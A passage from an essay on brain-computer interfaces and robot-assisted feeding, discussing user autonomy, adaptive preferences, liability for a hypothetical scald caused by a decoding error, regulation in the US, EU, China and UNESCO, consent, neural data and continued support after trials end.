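The participants' comments are more informative than their ratings. One wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything else, but said "what I do want to control is the speed". Another was happy with automation until something went wrong, and then wanted the robot to ask how to proceed. A third liked the idea of eating quietly with nobody else in the room, which a human carer can't offer.

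On average, participants said they would tolerate errors in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth. But they had seen only harmless errors, which the robot corrected on its next try, so their answers don't show how often they would accept being given the wrong food.

In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), eight people with motor impairments rated their independence at 3.25 out of 5 with their usual way of eating and 4.5 with the robot. The robot fed them successfully in 99 of 100 attempts, and the one failure came from an accidental press of the stop button. The participants rated the robot after a short trial, so novelty may explain some of the gain.

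Studies don't show a consistent difference between disabled and healthy participants. Healthy volunteers in the Araya study generally preferred full automation. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied on average when they steered the arm themselves, although full automation took much less effort. Among Bhattacharjee's participants, the six with the most limited movement gave the robot higher ratings for control, effort and daily use than the other four did, whichever version they tried. In *Learning Sequential Acquisition Policies for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2023), people with impairments were slightly less willing to use the robot again than people without, but only three people with impairments took part.

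One explanation is that people compare the robot with whatever they would otherwise have. A healthy volunteer compares it with their own hand, someone with a weak arm compares it with a slow but familiar method, and someone who can't move below the neck compares it with waiting for a carer. One of Bhattacharjee's participants said that for all its limitations, the robot "totally beats going hungry". If this explanation is right, healthy volunteers will tend to undervalue the independence a robot provides, and they won't learn from a few minutes in a laboratory how it feels to have software make the same choice for them every day.

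### Delegation, judgement and the power to object

On the most optimistic view of assistive robots, delegating to a capable machine extends a person's autonomy, just as someone who asks an assistant to make dinner still controls their evening. Farhadi and colleagues describe the human as the team's leader, who sets the objectives, makes the strategic decisions and watches for problems while the machine handles the details. On this view, steering every movement is mostly a burden, because a man who spends 45 minutes on a piece of fruit has less time and energy for anything else he wants to do.

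Critics can reply that a human assistant understands far more of a request than a robot does. A person notices a grimace, remembers that the user's sister is visiting and asks whether she'll be staying for dinner. A robot does these things only if someone has designed it to.

Human help has drawbacks too. The people Kögel and colleagues interviewed said that carers and relatives also have a say in decisions, so users have to compromise with them. A carer may be in a hurry or disapprove of the user having a second beer. A robot that fetches the beer when asked may follow the user's wishes more faithfully than a person would.

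This defence works only if the user chose the goal. A woman looking into the fridge might consider the yoghurt, remember she had one yesterday and settle on cheese. If a robot infers from her glance that she wants the yoghurt and fetches it, she gets something she was only considering. People partly find out what they want by choosing, so software that acts on an early guess can replace the user's judgement even when the guess is good.

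*The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* discusses executory control in implants that decode speech, where it protects the user's choice of whether to speak. The review lists predictive language models as a possible cause of lost control. The woman in the fridge example lacks executory control because she never told the robot to start. A start signal would restore it, but according to the review, such signals can make speech slower and less continuous.

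A strong argument for inferring the user's goal is that, without inference, a user with a noisy signal may be unable to get anything done. Software can also propose a goal and let the user accept or reject it. This leaves the final decision with her, provided that rejecting is about as easy as accepting.

Even healthy people with a working hand often accept what they are offered. In another part of their study, Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial that set the robot's share of control and started at 50% in each trial. Participants left the dial alone in two-thirds of the 192 trials, and the average setting was at or near 50% in just over half. The researchers acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced participants. Someone who needs several decoded commands to reject a proposal would probably accept proposals even more often.

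Inference also works worst when the user wants something unusual, as with the red and blue cups. Farhadi and colleagues add that models perform poorly on intentions outside their training data.

Users differ in which decisions they want to keep, so assigning movements to the robot and goals to the person won't suit everyone. The participant who wanted to delegate everything else insisted on controlling the speed of the fork, which an engineer would call a detail of movement. Someone else might not care about speed but care a lot about which piece of fruit comes first. Designers can't settle this in advance for everyone, so users need a way to take back particular decisions.

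Relational accounts of autonomy hold that people's autonomy depends on their relationships with others. On this view, it matters who set up the system, who can see what it has inferred and who can change it. Bhattacharjee (2019), in *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems*, studied potential users and caregivers in an assisted-living community, interviewed 15 experts, and came to treat robot feeding as a service that involves the whole community.

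Two women could have identical robots and decoders, with the same automation level and error rate, and still differ greatly in autonomy. One can see which habits the software has recorded and delete them, and her carer changes the settings when she asks. The other's family has removed wine from the robot's menu, and she can't tell whether the robot is unable to pour it or someone has forbidden it.

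Relatives can misuse a relational view by citing "the community" as a reason to overrule the user. The view can also undervalue privacy, which mattered to the participant who wanted to eat alone. Its defenders can answer that the power to object belongs first to the user and includes sending everyone out of the room. The harder problem is that objecting also takes a signal, so the people whose signals are least reliable have the least power to contest a mistake. Complaining later also won't stop a cup from tipping now. These users need a reliable way to stop the robot immediately and a person who will check its settings with them afterwards.

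The delegation argument is convincing when the user has picked the goal and can withdraw it. It doesn't justify letting a robot act on a guess about her goal before she has chosen one, even if it usually guesses right.

### Whether users come to want what the robot recognises

Over months, the user and the software adapt to each other, and the worry is that she will come to want only what the system handles well. She asks more often for things that the software recognises easily. It then records those choices as preferences and makes the same things even easier to request.

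Suppose a woman wants soup on half her days and curry on the other half. Curry takes more signals to request, so on one curry day in five she gives up and accepts soup. After 100 days, the records show 60 soups and 40 curries. The software then moves soup up the menu and curry down, and she starts giving up on two curry days in five. The next 100 days show 70 soups and 30 curries. Her tastes haven't changed, but the records would look the same if she had started wanting curry less often.

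Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has come to want only what is available. The woman who settles for soup doesn't have an adaptive preference yet, because she still wants curry. She would have one if she stopped thinking of curry even when someone offered it to her. The evidence for the different parts of this process varies a lot.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users change their behaviour to suit the decoder | Interviews support it |
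| Software that learns from past deliveries repeats its own errors | Follows from the arithmetic, but needs testing with users |
| Users stop requesting things that take more effort | Plausible, with indirect support from people's use of Collier's dial |
| Users stop wanting those things | Conjecture |

The clearest evidence of changed behaviour comes from a man in the Kögel interviews who had trained for a BCI racing competition. Getting upset about an error disturbed his brain signal and caused more errors, so he learned to suppress his emotions during training. He said, "You completely have to be dead inside." That is a burden, especially for someone who might use a BCI all day, but it is evidence about how he behaved while using the device, not about what he wanted from it.

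*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) predicts that as AI agents learn from brain data and act on it, users may become almost unable to tell their own intentions from the AI's actions. That would make it hard for them to object to the system's influence. The paper presents this as a possible future and offers no measurements.

*Consent in flux* argues that users can come to experience a BCI as part of themselves, which undermines the consent they gave when it was still a separate tool. Its main example is Nicole, who began to speak of the robot arm as her own on about the second day of training. It also treats users' habit of blaming themselves for errors as a sign that the device has become part of them. The interviews support this less well than the paper suggests. Nicole usually blamed the equipment, even though she felt the arm was hers, and the other implant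 user said his BCI felt like a tool. Still, a user's view of a device can change a lot in a few months, so asking for consent again seems sensible.

People can also come to want to do more with a device after long use. A 77-year-old woman with ALS in the same interviews painted at home with a BCI. Her pictures became more complicated over time, and she went from finishing a painting quickly to spending weeks or months on one. Painting software lets its user combine simple choices in many ways, whereas a robot with a list of eight meals doesn't. The range of things a user can make with her commands may therefore matter more than the number of commands the decoder recognises.

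To test whether preferences change, researchers could randomly choose which of two equally popular meals is easier for each user to request, and leave the system in place for several months. A carer would then offer both meals directly, using whatever yes-or-no signal the user can give most reliably. If users choose the two about equally often, the system had only made one harder to request. If they still favour the meal that had been easier, their preference has probably changed. That change could still come from ordinary familiarity, which also develops when a human carer serves the same dinner every night, so the experiment would need a comparison group fed that way.

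## Responsibility, regulation and continued support

A carer can easily correct a mistake such as serving the wrong dinner, but an injury raises the question of who should be held responsible. Suppose a woman with ALS is sitting at her kitchen table with a friend at 4 p.m. She tries to ask her robot for a blanket, but the decoder outputs "tea". The copilot has learned that she usually has tea at this time, so it treats the request as almost certain and skips the usual confirmation. The friend leans forward as the robot carries a hot cup across the table, and the tea scalds the friend's arm.

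### Who could have prevented the scald

| Person | What they controlled | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether the robot was on, and her brain signal, though imperfectly | That the robot sometimes fetches the wrong thing |
| Maker | The decoder, the copilot's prior, the rule for skipping confirmation, the arm's speed | How often the robot makes mistakes across all its users |
| Clinician | The recommendation to use a BCI, training, check-ups | That her signal might be getting harder to decode |
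| Caregiver | The temperature of the tea, the lid, the layout of the table | That visitors lean across the table |

The maker can foresee far more than the user because it sees many more errors. If the robot gets one request in 100 wrong after all its checks, a user who makes 20 requests a day sees a mistake about every five days. A company with 1,000 such users can expect 200 mistakes a day. It can't predict who will be scalded, but it can be sure that some of the mistakes will involve hot drinks. The maker also wrote the rule that skipped the confirmation, so it seems to bear most of the responsibility. The caregiver could have put a lid on the cup, but only if someone had explained that the robot might carry tea nobody had asked for.

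Several companies may make the parts of a single BCI system. The FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs describes a system whose electrodes, decoding software and assistive device come from three manufacturers. Such a system could hurt someone even if each part worked as specified.

### Whether a misread thought is an action

Lawyers have often defined an action as a willed bodily movement, which a paralysed BCI user doesn't make. *Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert et al., 2019) applies philosophical and legal theories of action to such users and suggests that a motionless person might still be acting. *When Thinking Is Doing* (Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, 2020) argues that lawmakers should widen the definition and generally treat BCI actions like any others. But it also argues that users have limited control over these devices and limited ability to foresee the results, and that this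 can change how we should judge the users.

Their view works well for deliberate harm. If the woman had used the robot to pour tea on her friend, nobody would excuse her just because her muscles hadn't moved. The accident is harder to judge because she wanted a blanket.

*Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* draws on two conditions from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A movement is someone's intentional action only if their intention represents it accurately and they control how it unfolds. The movement that caused the scald meets neither condition, because the woman intended something else and the robot's software steered the arm.

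The control condition may be too strict, though. If she had asked for tea and received it, getting the tea would seem like something she did, even though the software steered the arm. A darts player doesn't steer the dart after letting go either. Perhaps control matters only until she sends the request. She would then be responsible for requests she meant to make, but not for what the decoder or copilot substituted for them.

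People can also be responsible for events that aren't their own actions. The review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* reports that some ethicists compare BCI users to drivers, parents or dog owners, who are responsible for what their dogs do. Others treat an unintended action as a flaw in the device, so that the user doesn't bear the whole burden.

The comparisons don't fit the scald well. A driver can brake and a dog owner can shorten the lead, but this woman's only way to stop the arm may be the decoder that has just misread her signals. She may also need the robot in order to eat, while most people can manage without a dog. The comparisons would be fairer if she had switched off the confirmation step against advice, or had kept using the robot near visitors after it spilled tea twice that week.

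In opinion surveys, more responsibility falls on users. The same review cites one in which most BCI researchers agreed that users are responsible for what they do with a BCI. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2021), a journal editorial, describes strong support for this view in a German survey, but adds that users tend to deny responsibility for failed or harmful actions. Researchers and users both stand to gain from their answers. Responses to a general question about BCIs also don't show what people would think if a copilot had completed the action.

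### Records that could settle the case

*Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* warns that in young patients it may be hard to distinguish an intended harmful movement from a decoding error. The same problem arises with adults, who could blame the decoder for deliberate harm or might be unable to prove that they meant none. Investigators would need detailed records from the robot.

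| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Brain signal from the preceding seconds | Would a freshly calibrated decoder also have output "tea"? |
| Decoder's probability for each command | Was "tea" a clear winner or a near tie? |
| Copilot's prior and final probability | Did the signal or her habits decide the outcome? |
| What the screen showed, and for how long | Did she have a chance to object? |
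| Cancel signals | Did she object? |
| Camera images, planned path, speed and force | Did the robot detect the friend and stay within its limits? |
| Software versions, settings and last calibration | Had someone recently changed the system? |

Suppose the decoder favours "tea" over "blanket" by 3 to 1, and the copilot's prior favours tea by 9 to 1. The combined odds are 27 to 1, or 96%. If the robot skips confirmation above 95%, it fetches the tea without asking. Someone who saw only the 96% in the log would think the user had almost certainly asked for tea. With the full record, they could see that the brain signal alone gave tea only 75%, and that without the prior the robot would have asked the user first.

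Software versions matter because decoders change. The review *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, published in October 2026, proposes recording when each version of the hardware, software and decoder was in use. Otherwise, investigators could blame an accident on the wrong version.

Investigators cannot tell from any log what the user wanted, so they also have to ask her, preferably soon afterwards and without using the decoder. An error-related potential would be weak evidence that she noticed a mistake, because a detector that is right 69% of the time only slightly more than doubles the odds, and the spill itself could cause the same response.

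Keeping all of a user's brain recordings in case of an accident would seriously invade the user's privacy. The robot could instead overwrite the recordings every few minutes and save them only when someone reports an incident, much as a dashboard camera does.

### US guidance

The FDA's 2021 guidance isn't binding, and it excludes non-implanted BCIs, such as EEG caps. Where software controls a wheelchair or artificial arm, the FDA recommends that developers analyse the software's hazards, including any from updating the algorithm. It also recommends that developers make sure the failure of one component doesn't create an unacceptable risk. If they can't test the whole system together, they should explain how they would trace a malfunction to the component that caused it.

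A wrong command could count as a software hazard, but the guidance has no section on misread intentions. Its section on human factors covers the opposite problem, a user misunderstanding the device. The FDA recommends reporting safety results that cover harm to study participants, and it also wants developers to assess the safety of caregivers. The friend is neither a participant nor a caregiver, so a trial could leave her burn out of its main safety results.

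In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices describe in advance the changes they plan to make after sale, how they will test them, and what effects they expect. The maker then doesn't need a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A plan could cover regular recalibration, for example, but it should also require tests on unusual requests, because an update that strengthened the copilot's prior would make those requests harder to carry out. The guidance applies to devices going through FDA marketing review, so it will matter for BCIs only as they move beyond trials.

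The FDA has also made it easier for one trial device to control more equipment. HospiMedica's *FDA Approval Clears Path for BCI Integration with Personal Computing Devices* (2026) reports that Paradromics, an American implant company, can now connect its BCI to laptops, tablets and phones without seeking approval for each one, provided it follows an agreed testing process. The report doesn't mention robots, but many household devices can be controlled by phone, so the number of companies that might share responsibility for an accident could grow quickly.

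### EU law

In the EU, a BCI sold as a medical device must meet the Medical Device Regulation, whose general safety requirements protect patients, users and, where applicable, other people, such as a friend of the user. The regulation doesn't specifically mention the risk of a device misreading its user's intentions, so the maker has to identify that risk in its own analysis.

The AI Act comes closer to covering them. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, AI-enabled medical devices will fall under both the Act's high-risk rules and the medical device rules. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy, build in automatic logging and let a person halt them. The stated accuracy would cover wrong commands, but a maker might take the figure from cued tests, which leave out unintended activations. The Act's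 example of a way to halt a system is a stop button, which wouldn't help a user who can't press it.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* sets out the new dates. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, including medical BCIs, from 2 August 2028. MedTech Europe had recommended postponing the rules for such products, according to its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026). Companies can keep selling models lawfully on the market before the deadline without meeting the new duties, unless they change the design significantly.

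Different rules may apply to the robot. According to Cooley, if a company sells the arm as a household machine, most of the Act's high-risk rules won't apply to it directly, and the European Commission has to add equivalent health and safety requirements to the rules for machinery. An error in a decoder regulated as a medical device could therefore cause an accident with an arm regulated as a machine. The copilot's status would probably depend on which company sells it and for what purpose.

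The rules on compensation may matter more to the friend. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that one is likely. The friend might then not have to prove exactly how a neural network misread another person's brain signals.

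### China and UNESCO

China has gone furthest in approving implants, but its approval of NEO covers a glove that moves the wearer's own fingers, so it has little bearing on robots that carry hot drinks. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces* describes a Chinese expert consensus on the clinical use of implanted BCIs, which covers ethical review, informed consent and safety monitoring. A Chinese terminology standard for BCI medical devices took effect in January 2026, but only defines terms and sets no limits on decoding errors. These documents therefore give little guidance on misread commands.

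UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It isn't legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. The recommendation mainly covers rights and data, including freedom of thought, consent and privacy. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) reports that it also calls on developers, researchers and users to be accountable for their actions. That principle doesn't settle who is responsible for the scald, because the dispute is over whose action it was.

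### Consent through the device

The FDA suggests that trials of implanted BCIs enrol people who can understand and sign a consent form and can communicate by speech or typing. This makes the initial consent easier to trust, but it could exclude the people who need a BCI most. Developers can propose other criteria if they justify them.

Consent is harder to establish once a person is already using the system. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, a review, describes consent as a process in which researchers keep checking whether the participant is able to give it. *From trade-offs to translation* (2026) argues that one-time consent isn't enough for systems that adapt after people start using them. But if a user can communicate only through the BCI, she has to say through it whether she wants to keep using it, so any doubt about the decoder also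 makes her consent uncertain. For example, a speech decoder that dropped the word "not" from "I do not want to continue" would turn a refusal into agreement.

Repeating the question helps if errors are independent. With a yes-or-no decoder that is 87% accurate, the majority of five answers would be right about 98% of the time. A decoder that has drifted towards "yes" would repeat its mistake, so staff should reword the question so that "yes" sometimes means continuing and sometimes stopping. Someone who doesn't work for the maker should run the session, because the maker has an interest in the answer.

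Staff should require more evidence of what a user wants when a mistake would do more harm. If she seems to refuse to share her recordings, they can stop sharing them at once, because a mistake would do her little harm. If she seems to want the implant removed, they should check that she gives the same answer over several days, because a mistake could mean unnecessary surgery and the loss of her voice. *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* (2026) lists consent to treatment and testimony through decoded speech among the legal questions that need closer examination. The question of testimony could arise if a robot injures its user, who might have to testify through the same decoder that caused the injury.

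### Using brain recordings for training

Companies should ask users separately for permission to process their brain signals to run the robot and for permission to use those signals to train decoders for other people. The robot needs only the first to work, and a user who can't drink without the robot's help isn't free to reject a form that combines them.

According to a guide by the Canadian, German and British commissions for UNESCO, UNESCO's recommendation is that governments should require either an explicit opt-in or a legal basis before anyone collects or shares neural data, except in life-threatening emergencies. The legal basis is a large exception to explicit consent, because a government could permit some uses by law without asking the user. The recommendation also covers eye-tracking and other data that can reveal mental states, which matters for robots that users control partly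 by gaze.

Binding rules are less consistent. *Cognitive frontiers* describes a growing number of non-binding international documents alongside the first national laws. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Mass General Research Institute's *Strategies to Strengthen Data Privacy for Brain-Computer Interface Users* summarises a July 2026 paper on implant data that identifies unclear ownership as a problem.

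If a user withdraws consent, a company can delete the user's recordings, but the weights of a network trained on them still reflect that data unless the company retrains the network without it. Future decoders may also extract more from old recordings than anyone expected when the user consented. Kunz and colleagues, for example, found signs of silent counting in signals from implants meant for speech. A time limit on storage would reduce this risk but would leave less data for building decoders that work for more people.

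### What the October 2026 safety review found

*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* concludes that the evidence can't show which type of implant is safest. One count of long-term trials from 1998 to 2023 found only 67 people with implants but 165 publications, so adding up the participants in each paper would count many people more than once. Another review found that only 17.9% of 112 studies of movement BCIs assessed clinical outcomes.

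Surgery and the months after it are the best-documented period. In the BrainGate trial, 80% of the 342 adverse events were unrelated to the device. Some serious problems arose from the care around the operation. Two participants with earlier brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery, when their preventive medication was missing or interrupted. Another participant had a blood clot in the lungs while still off blood thinners.

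Results for implants inside blood vessels look good but come from very few people. Four participants in the SWITCH study had no blockage in the implanted vessel after a year, and all eight side effects were mild. But seeing no blockages in four people is weak evidence, because it is statistically compatible with a true blockage rate as high as about one in two.

Decoding accuracy alone can't show whether an implant is intact or brain tissue is injured. Researchers examined 980 electrodes removed from three people after about three to six years and found material damage, but how the damage related to electrical performance depended on the type of electrode. The review therefore recommends repeating the test under matched conditions when accuracy changes, and bringing in a clinician if the change persists.

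The review also counts losing a function that someone relies on as a safety problem if the loss could cause serious harm or leaves them with no alternative. This is useful for robot users, who could go without a drink when the decoder fails. But the review's proposed minimum set of safety data covers the person with the implant and has no field for injuries to other people. Hospitals that adopted it unchanged could record the woman's infections and lost signals in detail but miss her friend's burn.

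### When a trial or company ends

Support can end because a trial finishes, a company closes or a newer model replaces the old one. The user may then have the implant removed, or keep it in her head without using it. Removal means another operation and may leave some parts behind. The review found little data on what happens to people afterwards.

A company's failure can end support for devices it has already sold. The American company Second Sight sold a retinal implant that gave some blind people limited vision, then stopped supporting it when the company ran into financial trouble. More than 350 people had received its implants and could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts.

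A BCI could become useless if nobody recalibrates it, because its decoder may drift within weeks. A robot that depends on the maker's servers could stop working when the company switches them off. Makers could reduce both risks by letting the system run without an internet connection and giving carers the tools to recalibrate it. They could also set aside money for surgery to remove implants and leave the software with an independent organisation that could maintain it.

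Ienca, Valle and Raspopovic (2025) argue in *Clinical trials for implantable neural prostheses* that researchers can't assess these devices only through outside measures of safety and effectiveness, as they would a drug. The end of a successful trial can harm someone who has come to rely on a robot. According to the October review, existing studies support discussing technical help, removal and costs in advance, but don't establish a universal legal duty to keep supporting users.

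The review also proposes testing an alternative before surgery and keeping a record of it. For someone with ALS, one test isn't enough, because an alternative that works before surgery may stop working as the disease progresses. The Dutch woman with the home implant lost the use of her eye tracker years before she had to give up the implant. Her carers would have needed to keep checking which signals she could still produce and to prepare a replacement before the method she was using failed.
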